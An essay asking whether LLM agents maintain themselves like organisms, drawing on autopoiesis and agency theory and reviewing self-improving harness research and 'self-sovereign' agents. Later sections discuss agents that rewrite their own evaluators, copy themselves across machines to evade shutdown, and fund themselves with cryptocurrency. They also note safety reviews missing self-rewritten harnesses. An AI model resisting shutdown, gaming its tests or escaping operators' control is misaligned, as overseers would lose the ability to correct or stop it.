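The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, and those parts do the producing. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains how a cell does this. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which proteins fold and fit together. The membrane, which the cell also makes, keeps that fluid in the right state by controlling what enters and leaves.

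A cell has to keep replacing its parts, such as enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), because they eventually fall apart. Philosophers call this condition precariousness. It makes sugar good for the cell and poison bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. A stone has no such needs, since it stays a stone without doing anything.

Autopoiesis alone doesn't guarantee that a cell responds to danger in time. A cell might keep making its parts in the same way until the sugar ran out, and then die. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity to the theory in 2005. An adaptive system detects that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and changes its own state or its relation to its surroundings before it reaches those limits. It starts responding when the drift begins and stops once it has reversed the drift.

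### Closure of constraints

Varela called the circular organisation of a living system operational closure, meaning that each process depends on other processes in the system and helps to sustain them. But circular processes are common in nature, and Montévil and Mossio object in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015) that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't clearly explain how a cell's processes differ from other circular ones. Their own account, which Mossio also developed with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, starts by distinguishing processes from constraints.

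A process turns one thing into another, as when a reaction turns A into B. A constraint changes how the process runs, but the process doesn't alter it while running. An enzyme is a constraint on the timescale of a reaction because it speeds up the reaction and emerges unchanged. Over longer periods the enzyme breaks down, and the cell replaces it using ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. Both are unchanged when the new enzyme is ready, so they are constraints on its production, and the enzyme depends on them.

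Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if it meets these conditions:

- Every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other, with no later production step in between.
- Every constraint helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other.
- Nobody could divide the set into two separate closed sets.

A closed system can depend on constraints from outside it. In an example with five constraints, C1 to C5, the system consists of C2, C3 and C4, which help to produce one another. C5 acts on the system but comes from elsewhere. The system produces C1, which contributes nothing in return. A closed system also needs matter and energy from outside.

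The water cycle is circular but fails this test. Clouds become rain, rain becomes rivers, and rivers run into the sea, but these are stages of one flow shaped by the ground and the sun. An agent loop is circular in much the same way. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, but the loop doesn't produce the weights or the harness that shape it from outside.

### The bacterium and the three conditions for agency

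A system could maintain itself without acting on its surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set out what more it would need to be an agent. They compared earlier definitions and found a common core, in which a system does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derived three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces and sustains its own organisation, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
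- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it does this according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so its actions can succeed or fail for the system itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues use simple cases to show that two conditions without the other aren't enough:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
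|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No, the cell doesn't control the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No, the tremors follow no norm | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother does the warming | Yes, the kitten needs the warmth | No |
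| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium meets the individuality condition because its metabolism makes the enzymes, ribosomes and membrane that keep the metabolism running. This organisation also produces the bacterium's norms. Sugar is food for the bacterium because its metabolism can use sugar to keep running, so swimming away from sugar is a failure by the bacterium's own norms, not just by an observer's.

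Asymmetry is harder to define, because a bacterium and the water around it affect each other all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues write the interaction as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q stands for all the conditions that shape their interaction. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each changes in response to both. The last line adds the asymmetry, because the system itself changes p, a part of Q, during some period T.

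For a bacterium such as *E. coli*, p can be how often its flagella, the rotating threads that propel it, change direction. Each change makes the bacterium tumble and head in a new direction. Suppose it can swim only towards or away from the sugar, at 20 micrometres per second. It normally tumbles once a second, but only every two seconds while the sugar concentration is rising. Runs towards the sugar then average 40 micrometres and runs away from it 20, so each pair of runs brings it 20 micrometres closer. Changing p in response to the trend in concentration is enough to bring the bacterium closer, without a map or any knowledge of where the sugar is.

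This definition doesn't require the system to supply the energy for its actions. A diver and someone who falls off a cliff follow nearly the same path, and gravity supplies most of the energy in both cases. The dive counts as an action because the diver started it by changing the conditions with a few muscle movements.

### Boundaries that observers draw

An observer can treat almost anything as a system. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's individuality can't depend on an observer in this way. The observer is also an individual, and if another observer had to define that individual's boundary, the explanation would never end. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from people, whereas an organism has its own.

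Statisticians have a precise way to draw a boundary, the Markov blanket. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between internal variables I and external variables E if

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) · P(E | B)

Once you know B, you can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. Suppose a heater depends on the weather only through a thermostat. If you know the thermostat's reading, the outdoor temperature doesn't help you predict whether the heater is on. The reading is a Markov blanket between the heater and the weather, although the heater didn't make the thermostat and doesn't repair it.

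An LLM agent also has Markov blankets. The key-value cache depends on a user's files only through the text that the harness sends, so once you know that text, the rest of the disk gives no further information about the cache. But this blanket lies between the model and the harness, which are both parts of the agent. Another observer could choose different variables and draw a blanket around the user's whole computer.

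A cell's membrane may also work as a Markov blanket, but the cell produces that membrane itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets in the free-energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. Some philosophers see parallels between that theory and the accounts of Varela and Di Paolo, while others strongly object to equating them. Whoever is right, finding a Markov blanket isn't enough to show that a system produces its own boundary.

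### Where the parts of an agent come from

The theory of closure gives us a way to check an agent part by part. The agent here is again the model together with its harness. In this diagram, each arrow leads from a part to whatever produces or supplies it:

```
weights          ->  the developer's trainer               outside
harness code     ->  programmers, partly with coding agents mostly outside
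running process  ->  operating system and supervisor       outside
memory files     ->  the model's text, saved by the harness inside
power supply     ->  electricity company, paid by operator outside
```

The weights fit the definition of a constraint well because they determine how a context becomes a reply, and the forward passes leave them unchanged, much as a reaction leaves its enzyme unchanged. But unlike a cell, which builds new enzymes to replace those it loses, an agent that loses its weights needs a copy from someone else.

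Only the memory files feed back into the agent. To form a closed set, they would also have to help produce another part of that set, and to a small extent they can. For example, a heartbeat checklist could tell the agent to update a plan that contains rules for revising the checklist. OpenClaw lets the model replace its checklist, so each file could affect how the agent rewrites the other. On a generous reading, the two files meet Montévil and Mossio's conditions, with the weights and the harness as outside constraints, like C5.

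This small loop still differs from a cell because the files don't decay when the agent stops rewriting them. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude it, since their definition requires each process to run down if cut off from the others. An operator could make the loop precarious by having both files expire after a week unless the agent renewed them. The agent would then maintain a checklist and a plan, but not the weights that process them or the machine that stores them.

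The running process, however, is very precarious, since it ends almost at once when the power fails. It has no way to prevent this through its own activity, whereas a bacterium keeps itself alive by feeding.

Preventing a shutdown would not be enough either. The philosopher Justin Garson has a counterexample to simple definitions of self-maintenance, in which a laboratory gas leak knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak contributes to its own persistence, but it would be odd to call this its function. Closure of constraints seems to exclude the leak, because the gas doesn't make the hole and only stops people from closing it. Similarly, an agent that kept its operator from ending its process might run for longer, but it wouldn't be producing anything it runs on.

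### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that language models fail two of the three conditions, individuality and normativity, and partly fail the third, interactional asymmetry.

On individuality, they argue that people and their tools keep a model in existence, and that the model's own activity neither produces nor changes it. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

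On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the model, because its activity doesn't keep it from falling apart and its developers defined the error that training reduced. As further evidence, they point out that a model often continues after a mistake as if nothing had happened, although it can find the mistake when asked to check.

It is less clear whether LLMs meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts the computation, which then runs to the next token without the model steering it according to norms of its own. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's output changes the conditions for its later output. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect. They compare a model with these aids to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control over his life through notes and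 photographs.

Several of their premises describe a bare model better than an agent:

| Premise | Bare model | Agent with memory, tools and a timer |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of earlier processing remains | True, apart from the text and temporary caches | False, because saved notes and transcripts can affect later calls |
| Activity starts only with an outside prompt | True | Partly false, because a timer in the harness can send the prompt |
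| Mistakes go unnoticed until someone asks | Often true, though models trained to check their reasoning catch some | Often false, because failed tests and error messages reveal them |
| Its activity doesn't produce or change it | True of the weights | True of the weights, false of the notes |
| Its norms come from outside | True | Largely true, though the model can set intermediate goals |
| People keep it in existence | True | True of the usual arrangement, in which people supply the host |

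The timer is weaker evidence of asymmetry than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the system as a whole has to regulate its interactions, and that a component that follows a fixed rule regardless of the system's state acts on the system like an outside constraint. A heartbeat every 30 minutes fits that description. It would be more like the bacterium's tumbling if the agent changed the interval in response to its own condition, for instance by waking less often as its budget ran low. A model with access to the scheduler could do this, but usually because someone had told it to save money.

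An agent that sees a failed test or an error message can correct its mistake, so the claim that models don't notice errors is now a weak objection to agents. But correcting the mistake doesn't maintain the agent, because the user wanted the test to pass and the agent will run just as well if the test fails.

Memory and tools therefore weaken the argument from asymmetry much more than the arguments from individuality and normativity. Barandiaran and Almendros expected this, writing that such additions let models partly escape their reactive nature without making them genuine agents. They instead call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse and carry out tasks without having purposes of its own.

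### Jaeger's broader argument

Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can be an agent in the biological sense, even if it controls a robot. He gives three reasons:

- Organisms make themselves and so have a goal of their own, which is to stay alive. People supply an algorithm's goals and the computing environment it runs in.
- An organism's physical and symbolic sides are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers to keep software and hardware apart.
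- Organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous information. An algorithm has only a "small world", in which everything is already well defined.

Giving an agent a timer or a memory doesn't answer Jaeger's point about goals, because he already has in mind programs that act continuously on someone's behalf. His reasoning is less convincing where it relies on those goals coming from outside. Evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards sugar, so a goal can come from outside and still be the system's own. Jaeger can reply that swimming towards sugar now helps the bacterium survive. That is a good reply, but it relies on the claim that organisms make themselves, and where the goals came from then adds little to his argument.

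An agent's software is separate from its hardware, so an operator can move the agent's files to another machine and keep running it. Because the files can outlast the computer without any effort by the agent, the agent doesn't face the pressure to maintain a body that every organism faces. A bacterium, for example, has to maintain its body because it can't leave it behind.

Jaeger also concludes from the small-world argument that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations and are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the goal of each game, count against a strong version of this claim. Jaeger could answer that the games still have a fixed set of moves and a definite way to win. Either way, problem-solving ability is a poor guide to self-maintenance, since a bacterium maintains itself but couldn't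 solve any of these games.

Barandiaran and colleagues are more open than Jaeger to agents that aren't alive. They regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, because patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices might also form self-sustaining networks. A habit, for example, grows stronger with practice and fades without it, and several habits can support one another. A deployed model has no direct equivalent, because using a skill repeatedly doesn't change its weights. Notes that an agent keeps using and revising come closer, though they don't fade with disuse.

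### Organisms that depend on hosts

Organisms depend on their surroundings too, so an agent's need for electricity is weak evidence that it doesn't maintain itself. No organism makes its own energy, and Montévil and Mossio's theory allows for this dependence. A bacterium doesn't make the sugar it eats, but it makes the enzymes that digest the sugar, whereas an agent makes neither its electricity nor the hardware that uses it.

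Parasites are a harder test because they depend on a host for much more, although they still build themselves. A tapeworm has no gut and dies without a host. It absorbs food that the host has digested and uses it to build and repair its own tissues. Bacteria that can live only inside other cells also take many of their nutrients from the host, and some take energy in a form they can use directly, but they make their own proteins with their own ribosomes.

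A virus has no ribosomes, and outside a cell it does almost nothing. Inside a cell, the host's machinery reads the virus's genes and builds new viruses. An agent is similar in that its files do nothing until someone else's machine processes them. This similarity doesn't make an agent self-maintaining, because a virus doesn't meet the test of closure on its own either. An agent may be even further from maintaining itself, since a virus's genes cause the cell to build more of the virus, whereas an ordinary agent run fixes a bug or answers an email and leaves others to make the weights and hardware.

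### Spores and saved sessions

Some bacteria survive starvation by forming spores, which can remain dormant for years with almost no metabolism. If a dormant spore still counts as alive, an agent shouldn't fail the test merely because it does nothing between calls.

A dormant spore is a difficult case for theories based on continuous activity. Barandiaran and colleagues write that a frozen snapshot of a system is only a picture of a dead organisation. Montévil and Mossio look for closure over a period long enough to include all the relevant processes. For a spore dormant for 20 years, either that period must be longer than 20 years or the spore loses closure and later regains it. Neither answer is very natural, so the theories may need an exception for suspended organisms.

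Counting a dormant spore as self-maintaining gives little reason to count a saved agent session too. The bacterium made the spore's parts before it went dormant, and the spore has sensors that detect nutrients and trigger its return to growth, when it makes its own parts again. A saved session has no sensor of its own, so a harness or a person has to load it. The agent runs on weights and machines that others made, and it doesn't produce these parts before or after the pause, so it would depend on others even if it never paused.

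### Can something maintain itself a little?

If autonomy comes in degrees, an agent that writes its own notes might have a small amount of it. A candle flame is a simpler borderline case, because it melts the wax that feeds it but a person made the wick. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call it controversial whether self-organising physical systems of this general sort have a simple form of self-determination.

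Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no matter, but they also propose a measure of how tightly organised the parts of a closed system are. K(V) is the number of dependencies between constraints inside a volume V. If V starts small inside a cell and grows to include the whole cell and then its neighbour, K rises quickly as V fills the first cell, levels off at the edge, and rises again when V reaches the second. The steep stretches show where the organisms are, even if the two cells depend on each other. Montévil and Mossio expect the measure to be lower for a film of bacteria than for a single bacterium.

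K counts only dependencies that belong to a larger closed system, so a low K score can't show that an agent with an open chain of dependencies is partly closed. A better way to allow for degrees is to list which parts an agent produces, repairs or pays for, and how long it could continue if nobody else did these things. By that standard, an agent that only writes notes maintains itself in a very limited way, and one that also bought its own computing time would maintain itself more.

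### Agents that don't produce themselves

Many definitions of agency don't mention self-production. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An LLM agent that reads an inbox and sends alerts meets this definition. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like GPT as having agency without intelligence. As Barandiaran and Almendros present his account, agency requires the ability to act without outside control.

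Barandiaran and Almendros find such definitions of agency too liberal, because they don't separate an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from something that merely happens, such as being blown into it by the wind. This objection has some force against the textbook definition, which would make a thermostat an agent, but less against a definition that also requires planning or flexible pursuit of a goal.

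Which side is right matters little here, because the two sides are defining different things. An engineer who wants to know whether a program can book a flight needs a functional definition, but that definition doesn't cover whether the program makes or maintains what it runs on. An LLM agent can therefore meet the functional definition without maintaining itself.

### The firm, the model and its users

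The self-maintaining system might be larger than the agent. Customers pay an AI company for a model's work. The company spends the money on the staff, chips and electricity it needs to run the model and train its successor. The successor attracts more customers, whose payments fund the next cycle.

Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar case, a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on each other only indirectly, because other steps come between the hunt and its contribution to keeping the group alive. The group therefore has only a loose form of closure. The same is probably true of the AI company, since payments, purchases and months of engineering come between a model's answer and the next set of weights. Mossio and Bich allow that ecosystems and symbioses might realise closure, but they consider it highly unlikely beyond biology. Barandiaran and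 colleagues' definition could more easily include a company, because it can apply to social processes.

Even if the company, its model and its users form a self-maintaining system, it doesn't follow that the model or an agent built on it maintains itself. A heart helps keep a body alive, but it depends on that body and soon dies outside it. Unlike a heart, a model's weights can survive on a disk without the company, and the company can more easily do without them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the company kept operating with a newer model, and most of its users' conversations continued on that model.

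## Can an agent write its own harness?

A harness is an ordinary program, sometimes only 100 lines long, and coding agents write such programs every day. It is therefore the part of the host that an agent is best equipped to make for itself. There are four ways to contribute to it, each giving the agent more control over the software that runs it:

- Writing notes that steer later calls. The OpenClaw agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, for example, could rewrite the files that held their instructions.
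- Writing new tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own set of tools while it works on a software problem.
- Editing the harness code, such as the agent loop or the rules for compaction.
- Replacing the process that selects and runs the edits. This process picks a version of the agent to change, tests the result and determines whether to keep it.

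*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) counts learning reusable procedures and changing the rules for memory as changes to the harness. It does not count adding to a log or compacting the context under fixed rules.

Notes and harness code can also overlap. Pan and colleagues moved harness policies, such as when to retry and when to stop, out of the code and into a document that a model reads. For Live-SWE-agent, 2,900 tokens of text replaced 60,100 tokens of code. The new version solved 73% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 67% for the original, but used almost eight times as many input tokens. An agent with such a harness could change it by editing a text file, although a fixed program would still have to call the model and run the tools.

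### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, such proofs can't be obtained. For instance, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help.

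They started with one simple coding agent, which had a shell and a tool for viewing and editing files. An outer program then ran 80 rounds, each with these steps:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A model reads the parent's log from a benchmark task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
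4. The outer program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents face further tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give a similar rule for a later system, in which an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

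w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of the agent's working children. Suppose the three best agents score 50%, 45% and 40%, so m is 0.45. If the best agent has four working children, its weight is about 0.12. If the agent that scored 40% has none, its weight is about 0.38, so it is about three times as likely to be picked as the best agent.

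Letting weaker agents produce children was useful. In rounds 4 and 56 of one run, a child scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later included an agent that outperformed all its predecessors.

Over the 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better than the original at improving agents.

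The evolved harness also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. The model solved 19% of the tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one.

"Self-modification" is a loose description of this process. A parent agent edits a copy of its own code and stays unchanged in the archive. It never runs on the code it has written, so the process resembles reproduction more than self-repair. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the test tasks, so the editor and the agent under test had different weights. People also wrote the prompt that asked for improvements, and it gave the model the benchmark's private tests to help it diagnose failures.

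An earlier system, Gödel Agent, comes closer to literally changing itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it reads its current algorithm, measures its performance, alters its own code while running, and then calls the altered version.

### Better evidence for each edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on a single log, which may reflect a peculiarity of one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. The first compares the same agent's runs on different tasks. If the agent edits the wrong file on two tasks, the way it searches is probably at fault. The second compares agents from different lineages on the same task. If one succeeded because it ran the tests early, the agent that failed can change its own code to do the same.

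Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and allowed 200 test runs and 24 edits. On a subset of Polyglot, the new method raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, an earlier method that judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, reached 77.9% with the same budget. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the new method raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3%.

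On SWE-bench, the final result was six more tasks solved than at the start and three more than with the older method, which is weak evidence that the two methods differ. The Polyglot gain is far too large to be chance. The harness evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, from 16.7% to 26.7%, so it hadn't adapted only to Polyglot. But Liu and colleagues could afford few independent runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary from run to run.

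### An agent that edits the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the prompt that asks for improvements. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction by combining two parts in one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent reads past results and rewrites both the task agent and itself.

On Polyglot this did about as well as the original method. The advantage appeared in other fields, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at programming. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent that people had built. The first agent scored 0% only because it failed to answer in the required format, so the rise exaggerates the gain. The original method reached 59% after researchers rewrote its prompt for this task, and the difference from 71% was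 not statistically significant.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the meta agents had improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot control and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for grading olympiad mathematics, with the meta agent held fixed:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy, in percentage points |
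|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The evolved meta agents had added software for tracking scores and a memory of which changes had worked. With 200 rounds and permission to keep editing themselves, programs that started from scratch reached 61% and those with a head start reached 64%, again without a significant difference. The earlier experience clearly saved time, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result.

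### Starting from 49 lines

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave the model much less to start with. The first harness was a 49-line file with a short system prompt, a shell tool and a loop like the one in the failing-test example. It had no compaction and no time limits on commands. In each of five rounds, a model used the current harness to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running on the same harness in a new session, then read the complete records of those attempts and rewrote the harness for the next round.

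GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the file to 430 lines, so it wrote at least 381 of them. Without being told to, it added compaction, limits on long tool outputs and an independent review of its work. It had no access to the wider internet, but such techniques may well have been in its training data.

On tasks it had not seen during the process, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five points higher with its own harness than with the 49 lines, matching OpenAI's Codex harness. GLM-5.3, a model from another company, made a similar gain and matched Claude Code. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than two points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended up with a worse harness than it started with. A model apparently has to be quite capable to write itself a better harness.

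The gains were also uneven. On five other benchmarks not used in the process, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by about 12.5 points, but most of the increase came from BrowseComp-Plus, and the other four scores barely changed.

### What the agents could not change

All four systems let agents rewrite a large part of their harness, but people controlled everything around it:

| System | What the agents could edit | Evaluator | Outer loop | Weights | Budget |
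|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and workflow | Coding benchmarks | Fixed archive and selection rule | Frozen | 80 rounds, with time limits |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Tools and workflow | Coding benchmarks | Fixed search and types of comparison | Frozen | 200 test runs and 24 edits |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Fixed tests for each field | Fixed selection rule in the main experiments | Frozen | A set number of rounds, such as 100 for paper review |
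| Xu's system | All harness code above a fixed interface for calling the model and running commands | The benchmarks' own graders | Fixed program, update prompt and checks | Frozen | Five rounds, then two more for some models; at most 500 new lines in a round |

An agent that could rewrite its own test might find that the easiest way to score higher is to make the test easier, which is a practical reason to keep the evaluator out of its reach. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) relaxes this restriction by letting evaluators evolve together with the agents, though the standard can change only between stages of the search. This makes it possible to work on proofs and research papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly.

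The outer loop also protects the agents from their own mistakes. An agent can damage the code it needs to make repairs, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) stresses that strict isolation is necessary to keep the search from breaking itself. In Xu's system, a new harness must complete a run with a simulated model before it replaces the old one. If it fails, the outer program keeps the old version and starts a repair session. The agent writes the repair, but it depends on the outer program to detect the failure and call it again.

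No system in the table fully replaces the process that selects and runs the edits. Hyperagents comes closest, since the meta agent can change how it proposes edits, and in a preliminary experiment it could also change the selection rule. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. They suggest moving that boundary outwards step by step, eventually to the hardware, but their experiments do not go that far.

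It is also unknown how long such gains can continue. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that progress levels off if the range of changes an agent can reach stays the same. It suggests that a better harness might widen that range even with frozen weights, and proposes an experiment to test this. It also warns that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so they can miss a harness that an agent has rewritten between assessments.

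As for self-maintenance, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the code in its final harness, so agents can already make a part of the host that people usually make. But the new harness, like an agent's note files, doesn't decay when left alone, and the agent wrote it to score higher on somebody else's tests. Agents must also keep their ability to edit code, which resembles a condition for survival, but the outer program imposes that requirement, whereas a bacterium that stops making enzymes dies whether or not anyone checks.

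### A regulator for when to act

An agent-written harness still runs only when something starts it. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe tries to have the agent decide through its own regulation, rather than through an outside orchestrator, when to act, wait or ask for help. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the work without specifying whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

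The operator is a set of six connected subsystems that work like thermostats. The harness gives the model a description of their current state in words, but no instructions about what to do. The model's next action can then depend on this internal state as well as on the latest message.

Gerpe tested this with models from three providers in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 920 experimental cells. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. An opponent called Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. With ten rounds left, defecting against Grim earns at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while continued cooperation earns 30. A reciprocating opponent may return to cooperation,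 so a single defection can lose fewer points.

The models with the full regulator cooperated more with some opponents than others, with an especially clear difference between Grim and reciprocating players. This shows that the set-up can work, but not that the regulator caused the difference, since a model might adapt to its opponent just by reading the earlier moves. Gerpe leaves open whether the regulator is necessary, whether its wording simply primed the models, and whether it earned them more points. The game also requires a move every round, so it is a poor test of when an agent should start acting or wait.

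Gerpe designed the regulator, and the models neither built nor maintain it. The regulator is part of the harness and therefore part of the agent, and unlike a fixed heartbeat, it responds to the agent's state. This strengthens the case that the agent meets Barandiaran and colleagues' interactional asymmetry condition for agency. It gives less support for their normativity condition, because a person chose what the thermostats regulate.

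*Gubernaut* (2026) argues for keeping the regulator separate from the model. Its controller is ordinary deterministic code that checks for problems such as a hostile conversation or an agent repeating itself. A second language model in that role could share the faults of the model it supervises. This design is sensible for reliability, but it leaves even more of the regulation to the programmer.

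### Writing code for the next model

Agents also write software for the companies that develop them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Engineers increasingly give Claude a goal and let it choose the method.

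If some of that code trains models or runs the inference service, today's Claude is helping make the weights and the host of a later Claude. The loop in which a company's models help produce their successors is then technical as well as financial. But the figure comes from Anthropic itself, and it measures who wrote the code without showing who chose what to build or how much of the code is used for training or inference.

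Suppose a Claude session fixes a bug in Claude Code, and an engineer merges the fix. The next day, thousands of other sessions run on the improved harness, many with the same weights. If the weights were the agent, the agent would have repaired part of its own harness. But if the agent is one model and harness working together, it has repaired a harness for other agents, and its own run may have ended before the new version came out.

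As in the failing-test example, the quality of the work doesn't affect whether the session keeps running. Anthropic decides whether to merge the code, when to train the next model and which version to run. A Claude session contributes some code to its successor and a company has to assemble the rest, whereas a bacterium gives its daughter cells working ribosomes and a membrane, which they use to keep making their own parts.

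## Can an agent earn what it costs to run?

An agent that can write its own harness still needs someone to pay for its model calls. Usually that is an operator with an account, but an agent with something to sell could in principle pay for itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use the title's term for an AI system with four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
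- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running, without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods and tools when its circumstances change.

The term suggests more independence than the definition requires. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's highest goal, such as a steady income, and that the agent only chooses how to pursue it. They expect agents to become self-sovereign in stages:

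| Level | What the agent can do | How someone can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Work through long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and machines | End the process or withdraw its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Shut down its machine or close its account |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself on new machines | Take copies down faster than the agent starts them |
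| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its methods and code when platforms or markets change | Only with several organisations acting together |

Agents don't have to acquire these abilities in this order. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of its own harness, which is part of what Level 4 requires, but somebody else paid for every token.

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs:

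E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the average revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a day. Its costs over the same period are model calls (inference), outside tools, rented machines and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that spends $10 a day on model calls, $2 on tools, $1 on a server, $0.50 on fees and $1.50 on failed attempts has to earn an average of $15 a day to cover these costs.

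An agent with small savings can go broke even if it breaks even on average. If an agent spends $15 a day and has a one-in-ten chance each day of getting a job that pays $150, its expected revenue equals its spending. But if it starts with $150, the chance that it runs out of money before its first job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Qu and colleagues therefore include reserves in their design. They also point out that researchers lack good tests of profitability, because an agent can complete a task and still spend more on tokens than the task pays.

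### How a provider can stop an agent that has money

A Level 2 agent runs on a machine or through an account provided by a company, which can end the run however much money the agent has. With a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent doesn't need a bank, which would ask for a person's identity, because anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend from it. Some model services and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency. But if the only copy of the key is on a server and the provider switches that server off, the money stays in the wallet and nothing is left running to spend it.

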